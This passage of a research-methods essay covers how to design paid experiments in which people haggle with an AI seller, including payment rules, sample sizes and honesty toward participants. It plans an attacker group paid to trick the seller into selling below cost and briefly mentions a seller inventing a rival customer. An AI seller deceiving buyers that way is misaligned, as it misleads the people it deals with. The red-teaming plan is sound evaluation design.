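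Godazgar and colleagues had groups of three divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision and didn't know which label others saw for them. In groups with both labels, AI-labeled players earned an average of 72.5p a round, compared with 87.9p for human-labeled players. AI-labeled players received about 0.7 points less in opening offers. They also earned less in deals that all three players accepted, so being left out of deals wasn't the only reason for the gap.

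Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents, and others read that the AI might be acting for people who had delegated their decisions. The gap was 16.0p with independent agents and 14.8p with delegates. This is only weak evidence that the beneficiary didn't matter, because the 95 percent interval for the change in the gap runs from a reduction of 8.4p, about half the gap, to an increase of 6.9p. Participants also may not have thought about who would receive a delegate's earnings.

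This penalty is a bias only to the extent that it comes from the missing beneficiary. If customers are also less generous to an AI that earns money for a shop, a study should reproduce that behavior, and removing the AI label to make people behave more fairly would make the study less accurate.

Participants must also believe that the beneficiary exists. Gneezy describes an experiment by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore in which strict anonymity seemed to make people doubt that anyone would receive the money they gave away. In the three-player experiment, 9.2 percent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted that the AI players were really AI. Paying a real beneficiary, and explaining how the payment is made, gives participants less reason for such doubts.

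The missing beneficiary can also make an agent look more exploitable, because people may lie more readily to a machine when nobody loses money. But they also have little reason to keep haggling. In the car study, these two biases worked in opposite directions, so its average price could be too high or too low.

### Rare weaknesses

Average prices barely reflect a trick that only one buyer in a hundred discovers. If each participant independently has a chance *q* of finding the trick, the chance that at least one of *N* participants finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* at 1 percent and 41 participants, the chance is 34 percent, so in about two studies in three nobody would find it. A shop with 1,000 customers who tried equally hard could expect about ten to find it.

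Researchers would need 299 participants to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the weakness at least once. They could also try to raise *q*. If pay tripled *q* to 3 percent, 41 participants would have a 71 percent chance of finding the weakness. When *q* is small, tripling it helps about as much as tripling the number of participants.

Apparently, none of the 41 visitors in Schneider and colleagues' study matched the pre-test participant's negative price. Even if none did, as many as about 7 percent of similar visitors could do so.

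The formula requires independent attempts. Bystanders who copy a trick, or journalists who share a Slack channel, don't count as separate discoverers, and repeated rounds by the same person don't count as new participants. If 1 percent of people know a trick, a sample of 41 people playing ten rounds each is less informative than a sample of 410 people.

Ordinary pay per point may also do little to encourage people to search for rare tricks. Suppose a buyer could spend five minutes on an unusual idea that has a 1 percent chance of winning her all 60 points of surplus. At 10 cents a point, the attempt earns her 6 cents on average, but her effort costs $1 at the rate used earlier. The prize would have to be at least $100 to justify the attempt. A study can therefore pay enough to measure ordinary haggling and still give people little reason to look for the worst failure.

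### Curious volunteers and indifferent customers

Volunteers sometimes try harder than paid participants would. Unpaid visitors to the car study spent about 8.4 minutes on each negotiation. Under the model's assumptions about effort and skill, their enjoyment of each point must have been worth about 12 cents to them, more than the pay in the example. The comparison is rough because they spent some of that time reading ChatGPT's long messages, but it shows why researchers shouldn't assume that an unpaid buyer gives up after 15 seconds.

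Paying people can also change who takes part. Cox and Sadiraj note it may attract those who care most about money, although they cite a 2014 experiment on social preferences by Falk and others that found little sign of this. A study that replaces curious visitors with paid participants may gain control over incentives but lose some of its most inventive attackers.

Real customers, like unpaid participants, often make little effort to negotiate. Few people would haggle for ten minutes to save 30 cents on a snack, but many would to save $2,000 on a car. An unpaid study may therefore come close to predicting what a snack shop's agent would earn from ordinary customers, while a highly paid study would make those customers look too determined. For a car dealer, the highly paid study is more realistic. Participants' pay should reflect what customers stand to gain, which may be very little.

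### When an unpaid study is enough

Researchers can show that a failure is possible, find confusing instructions or collect tricks for a later test without paying participants. If they want to know how people treat an agent when nobody has told them to maximize their earnings, they may learn more without performance pay.

Results from unpaid participants are also useful when the lack of pay makes the finding less likely. If unpaid buyers who barely try can still buy a camera below the seller's cost, paid buyers probably can too. If unpaid human persuaders outperform an AI, low effort can't explain the result. It could explain the result if the buyers fail or the AI wins, so those findings need more support.

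## A paid study design worked through with numbers

An online shop that tests its AI seller on people needs to know how much the results depend on what participants are paid. Researchers could recruit about 260 buyers and have each haggle by chat over a camera in six separate rounds. All buyers would face the same seller, but researchers would randomly assign each one a flat fee, a low rate per point or a high rate per point. A separate group of 100 people, the attackers, could win a prize for getting the seller to accept a disastrously low price.

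### The bargains and the pay

In each round, the buyer learns what the camera is worth to her. The six values are 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 points, in random order. The seller's cost is always 60 points lower, so the two have 60 points to divide, but the buyer doesn't know this. If the camera is worth 100 to her and she pays 70, she gains 30 points, or half the surplus. If they don't reach a deal, both earn nothing. The software blocks prices below zero or above the buyer's value.

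The flat-fee group gets $28 for a session of about an hour. At the end, a computer draws one of the six rounds for everyone. The low-rate group gets $26.20 plus 6 cents for each point gained in that round, and the high-rate group gets $10 plus 60 cents a point. A buyer who averages 30 points can expect $28 in any group. The groups therefore differ in how much a better deal is worth, but little in overall pay.

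The table shows what ten more points in one round are worth to a buyer under these rules and some alternatives.

| Payment rule | If that round counts | On average |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 cents a point, one round drawn | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| 60 cents a point, one round drawn | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 cents a point, all rounds | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| One percentage point more chance of $60 per point, one round drawn | 10 points more chance of $60 | $1.00 |
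| One prize for the best buyer | Nothing, unless she overtakes a rival | Depends on the rivals |
| $100 for any price below the seller's cost | Nothing, unless the price falls below cost | Depends on the seller |

On average, the high rate pays as much for extra haggling as the 10 cents a point in the earlier camera example, and the low rate pays a tenth of that. The low rate is still worth testing because many online bonuses are about this small, and Gneezy warns that small payments can reduce effort.

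### One round or all six

Paying for all six rounds can distort choices, although it seems simpler. In an example from Ohio State University, someone who prefers a piece of fruit to a single shoe may still choose the left shoe in one decision and the right shoe in the next, because she values a pair of shoes more than two pieces of fruit.

Risky bargains can combine in a similar way. The cautious buyer described earlier, whose utility is the square root of her earnings, would risk a guaranteed 30 points for a chance at 40 only if that chance was above about 87 percent. If she faces this choice in all six rounds and every round counts toward her pay, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so she holds out whenever the chance is above about 76 percent and looks less cautious than she is.

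In *Incentives in Experiments*, Healy, Azrieli and Chambers give a theoretical argument for paying for one randomly chosen decision. They assume only that people never choose a dominated gamble, meaning one that another gamble matches or beats whatever happens. Under random-round payment, a buyer who takes a deal she likes less in round three is worse off if the computer draws that round and no better off if it draws another, so she has no reason to take it. Healy and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, random payment is essentially the only incentive-compatible rule. Paying for every decision instead requires assuming that the options a person likes best one at a time also make up her favorite bundle, which is false in the shoe example.

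Cox and Sadiraj are more skeptical. In one experiment they describe, 83 percent of people chose an even chance of €10 over a certain €4 when this was their only decision. The share fell to 52 percent among people who had first chosen between a certain €3 and an even chance of €12 and knew that only one of their two decisions would count. The first decision apparently made the certain €4 look better.

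The disagreement is partly about how people think about the draw. A buyer who treats each round as if it were the one that counts can ignore the others. If she instead works out her overall chance of every possible payment, random-round payment is sound only if her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom of expected utility theory, mixing the same third prospect into two options doesn't change which one a person prefers.

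Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016) reviewed the practical evidence in *Experimental Methods: Pay One or Pay All* and concluded that paying for a subset of decisions usually works at least as well as paying for all of them. Paying for one random round is reasonable here. Researchers should analyze the first round separately, because no earlier bargain can have influenced it. Cox and Sadiraj note that only a single decision per person is incentive-compatible under every theory of choice, but a study designed that way would need about twice as many buyers.

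### Lottery tickets

With random-round payment, a buyer's attitude to risk can still affect how they negotiate. The lottery tickets described earlier are meant to remove that influence, and Cox and Sadiraj credit Roth and Malouf with introducing them to experiments in 1979. In the camera study, a buyer who gained *x* points in the drawn round would have an *x* percent chance of winning $60.

There are then only two possible bonuses, $60 and nothing. If we call the utility of the first 1 and of the second 0, the expected utility of *x* points is

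(*x*/100) × 1 + (1 − *x*/100) × 0 = *x*/100.

Each extra point adds the same utility, however much the buyer dislikes risk. Theorists find this useful because the predictions of many bargaining theories depend on each side's utility, which researchers normally can't observe.

In an ultimatum experiment that Cox and Sadiraj cite, Stahl and Haruvy found that having players divide lottery tickets for a prize, rather than money, did not change offers or responses. Risk attitudes may have mattered little in the game, or the tickets may not have changed them. The shop doesn't need tickets anyway, because it wants buyers to be as cautious as real customers.

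### Why a prize for the best buyer encourages gambling

With 80 buyers in the high-rate group, bonuses would total about $1,440. Researchers might be tempted to offer that sum as a single prize for the buyer with the most points in the drawn round, shared if buyers tie.

In a simple example, each buyer can either accept 30 points or hold out for an even chance of 45 points or nothing. With a bonus of 60 cents a point, she should accept, because accepting pays $18 and holding out pays $13.50 on average. With the prize instead of the bonus, if everyone else accepts, accepting gives her an 80th of the prize, again $18, while holding out gives her an even chance of winning all of it, worth $720 on average. If most buyers hold out, accepting is worth almost nothing, because somebody will almost certainly get 45 points. Every buyer therefore has a reason to hold out, and if they all do, the prize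 causes about half of the negotiations to end in an impasse.

Gambling by the attackers is useful because the researchers want to find rare failures. Each attacker gets $28, plus $100 if she buys a camera below the seller's cost in any round. The researchers tell her the seller's cost so she knows what to aim for. By the earlier estimate, $100 is just enough to make long shots worth trying. A single prize for the worst deal for the seller would be less effective, because an attacker who had found a modest trick might stop there, assuming that someone else had already found a better one.

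After the session, the researchers should replay each winning conversation against 50 fresh copies of the seller. The shop should worry more about a trick that works in 40 replays than about one that works in only one. If none of the 100 attackers succeeds, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as about 3 percent. The researchers should exclude the attackers' prices from the averages for ordinary buyers, since the attackers had different information and a different goal.

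### When people misunderstand a sound rule

The researchers may also want to know what buyers believed, such as how likely they thought the seller was to go below 70. Economists often pay for such answers with the binarized scoring rule, which uses Roth and Malouf's idea. A buyer who states a probability *q* has a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of a prize if the event happens and a 1 − *q*² chance if it doesn't. The table shows her chances when the true probability is 80 percent.

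| Stated probability | Chance of prize if it happens | Chance of prize if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the participant believes the probability is 80 percent, reporting 70 percent lowers her chance of winning the $8 prize by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on average. Reporting 70 percent can even look better to her, because it lowers her chance of winning by 5 points if the event happens but raises it by 15 points if it doesn't.

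In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the rule on students who already knew the true probability. Explaining the rewards in detail led to more false answers, which leaned towards 50 percent. In another group, errors started low and rose as feedback gradually revealed the chances of a reward. The students apparently understood the question, but the incentives distorted their answers. In the 2020 version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), more than 40 percent of answers were false when the incentives were transparent, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful.

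Danz and colleagues suggest two tests for any payment rule. Explaining the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people choosing directly among the possible rewards should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized scoring rule failed both tests. Giving people a calculator for their overall chance of winning reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

Researchers can adapt the second test for a pilot of the camera study by asking buyers which of several outcomes they would prefer, such as a price of 60, a price of 70 or no deal, when the camera is worth 100. Someone on the high rate who picks 70 has probably misunderstood how she earns money. Someone who prefers no deal to a price of 95 might also have misunderstood, or she might resent the price, so the researchers should ask her why.

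It may be enough to ask participants about their beliefs without paying for their answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which complex payment rules did not always produce better answers than simply asking.

### How many buyers

The main outcome is the buyer's average share of the surplus over her six rounds, with each impasse counted as zero. The researchers want to detect a difference of 0.08 between two groups. That is 4.8 of the 60 points, worth $2.88 to a high-rate buyer if the round counts. They assume that shares in a single round have a standard deviation of 0.25.

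They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists, using the usual 5 percent significance level. With one round per buyer, the number needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.08² ≈ 154.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and 80 percent power.

Six rounds give a better estimate of how each buyer bargains than one round does, but they provide less information than six separate buyers would, since a persistent haggler will probably persist every time. If results from the same buyer have a correlation of 0.4, averaging six rounds multiplies the required number of buyers by (1 + 5 × 0.4)/6, or one half, so the researchers need about 77 buyers in each group.

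| Plan | Buyers per group |
|---|---|
| One round | 154 |
| Six rounds | 77 |
| Twelve rounds | 69 |
| Six rounds, standard deviation of 0.30 | 111 |
| Six rounds, correcting for all three comparisons between groups | 103 |
| Six rounds, difference of 0.04 | 307 |

Doubling the number of rounds reduces the required group size by only eight buyers and would tire the participants, so recruiting more people is usually the better use of money. To keep the group size at 77, the researchers should name one main comparison in advance, between the high rate and the flat fee. If a tenth of buyers drop out, the researchers need to recruit 86 for each group, or 258 in all.

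The standard deviation and the correlation are guesses until a pilot provides better figures. Pay might narrow the spread of results, so the analysis should allow the spread to differ between groups.

A study of this size is less suited to measuring how often buyers walk away. To detect a fall in the impasse rate from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 buyers per group with one round, or about 100 with six rounds if the same correlation applies. The study also can't reliably show whether pay changes the ranking of two sellers. Detecting a change of 0.08 in the gap between them would take about 154 buyers in each of four groups, which is twice as many groups as this study has and twice as many buyers in each.

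### What participants are told

Experimental economists do not lie to participants. Vernon Smith later wrote of his objection to deception, "My real reason was that it is immoral," but Gneezy also gives practical reasons for the rule. People who doubt the instructions may not respond to the incentives in them, and there is some evidence that deception spoils later studies. In an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter that Gneezy cites, fewer people came back for a second study after learning that the first had deceived them, and many of those who did return behaved differently. A review by Ortmann and Hertwig found that people became suspicious after being deceived themselves, but found little evidence that a laboratory's reputation for deception spread to others.

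Gneezy thinks the rule against deception has become too rigid, especially online. Economists and psychologists recruit from the same websites, and psychologists often deceive people. Participants can't easily tell whose study they are in, so honest economists may get little credit for their honesty. Gneezy would keep the strict rule in physical laboratories but ban only lying online, so researchers there could sometimes mislead people without stating anything false. Gneezy also raises the option of an online platform with strict rules that every participant knows about.

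Telling buyers that the seller "may be a person or an AI" when it is always an AI would mislead them, even if the researchers could argue that it wasn't a lie. Gneezy's online rule might permit this, but it would be a poor choice here because the study compares promises of money, and a buyer who suspects one trick may also doubt that she will get 60 cents a point. If her doubts make her bargain like someone on a flat fee, the researchers will conclude that pay has no effect.

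Economists generally accept that researchers can withhold their hypotheses and the conditions other participants face, so the buyers don't need to know the seller's cost or what the other groups earn. But the researchers should tell the buyers that the seller is an AI, as a shop's customers would normally know, and that everything in the instructions is true. They should also say that the seller's own claims may be false. Otherwise, an AI that invents a rival customer would be deceiving people on the researchers' behalf.

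A later version of the study could include human sellers without deceiving participants, using a method Gneezy describes. Eckel and Wilson told participants they would face both real and simulated opponents, and paid them only for the games with real ones.

The buyers also need to know who gets the seller's money, since people may treat an agent differently when a person receives its earnings. The researchers could recruit one owner for each buyer and pay each owner $5 plus 10 cents for every point the seller earns in the drawn round. If the seller sells below cost, the owner loses 10 cents a point, up to $4, because the highest cost is 40 and the lowest price is zero. This rate should be the same in all three groups so that the owner's stakes don't change along with the buyer's. The attackers' instructions should say that their seller has no owner.

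With average payments of $28 to each buyer and $8 to each owner, the main study costs about $9,300. Paying the attackers adds $2,800, plus $100 for each one who succeeds.

### Instructions, questions and walking away

Smith advised experimenters not to give an abstract good a realistic name, because participants might bring their own feelings about it into the experiment. But realistic wording can help people understand a task. Gneezy describes a logic puzzle that Enke and colleagues presented either with abstract cards or as a question about the drinking age in a bar. About 20 percent of people solved the abstract version and 60 percent solved the bar version. Raising the reward from nothing to several months' pay made no significant difference.

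The instructions should therefore describe a buyer, a seller and a camera, and make clear that the camera exists only in the study and is worth exactly the stated number of points. Both sides should see the same description of its condition, so the seller can check a claim about a scratched lens.

Buyers should then have to answer a few questions correctly before they start, as Fu and colleagues required. They should have to say what they would earn at a price of 60, what they would earn without a deal, how many rounds count, and who receives the seller's points. The researchers should record how many attempts each buyer needed and compare this across groups. They should avoid questions about when it is rational to reject an offer, like the one in Osaka.

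An impasse has to cost the paid buyers money, so they lose whatever they would have gained from a deal and should get no replacement round or consolation payment. Buyers in every group should be free to settle or leave early. A fixed time for each round would prevent rushing, but rushing may be one of the main ways a flat fee changes results, which is what the study is supposed to measure.

### Keeping the seller the same

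An AI company can update a model during a study, so researchers should use a dated version that the company has promised not to change, and test all three groups on the same days. If they test the flat-fee group in March and the high-rate group in May, a change in the model could look like an effect of pay. They can also send the seller the same 20 messages each morning and check whether its replies have changed.

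The seller's prompt should state the seller's cost, the share of the surplus it should aim for and how it should value an impasse. The prompt must be the same for all three groups and must not mention the buyer's pay. If the shop uses software to block sales below cost, the researchers have to decide whether to leave it on. Leaving it on tests the product that customers will meet, but the attackers' task makes sense only with it off.

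Fu and colleagues' account of GPT-5.4 is a useful example to follow. They published their prompts and explained how much of the bargaining the model could retain. They also reported leaving the temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary, at its default of 1.

### Buyers who ask a chatbot

A buyer taking part from home can paste the seller's message into another chatbot and ask how to reply. At the high rate, this is an easy way to earn more money. With a flat fee, it might save her some thinking but wouldn't increase her pay.

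Chatbot use could produce nearly all of the 0.08 difference in average share that the researchers had planned to detect. If a chatbot helps a buyer gain 15 more points, her share rises by 0.25. If 10 percent of flat-fee buyers and 40 percent of high-rate buyers use one, the average shares will differ by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, even if the higher rate doesn't make anyone haggle harder.

Online study participants already commonly use language models for writing tasks. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 percent of people surveyed on an online research platform said they had used one to help answer open-ended questions. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of online workers used one to summarize a text. Asking workers not to and making it harder,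 for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Neither study involved bargaining, where short messages and quick replies may discourage people from consulting a chatbot. However, chatbots have also become more capable and popular since these researchers collected their data.

The main comparison is safest in a laboratory. Fu and colleagues banned phones and tablets and gave participants no internet access through the experimental software. Online, researchers can disable pasting, record typing and pauses, and ask buyers afterwards whether they had help, promising that the answer won't affect their pay. They should be wary of excluding people because a message sounds like a chatbot's. A dozen words are too few to judge, and if high-rate buyers write more carefully, such exclusions could remove the most motivated buyers.

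Real customers can use chatbots too, so a shop may want to know what happens when they do. The researchers could add a group that earns the high rate and has a chatbot built into the screen. This group should also bargain in the laboratory, so that differences in setting aren't mixed with the chatbot's effect when it is compared with the other laboratory buyers.

### What to report

A report of such a study should state:

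- the fixed payment, the rate per point, the chance that each round counts, and what ten more points were worth on average
- the buyer's value and the seller's cost in every round, and how the researchers scored an impasse
- the full instructions, including what they said about the AI and who received its earnings, and whether that person was actually paid
- the comprehension questions and how many attempts people needed, by group
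- the model's version, settings, memory and complete prompt, the test dates, and any limits that software placed on prices
- the planned sample size with the assumptions behind it, and how many people started, finished and dropped out of each group
- every attempt to trick the seller, including the failures, with the attackers' results kept separate
- the rules on using chatbots, how the researchers enforced them, and how many people admitted to using one
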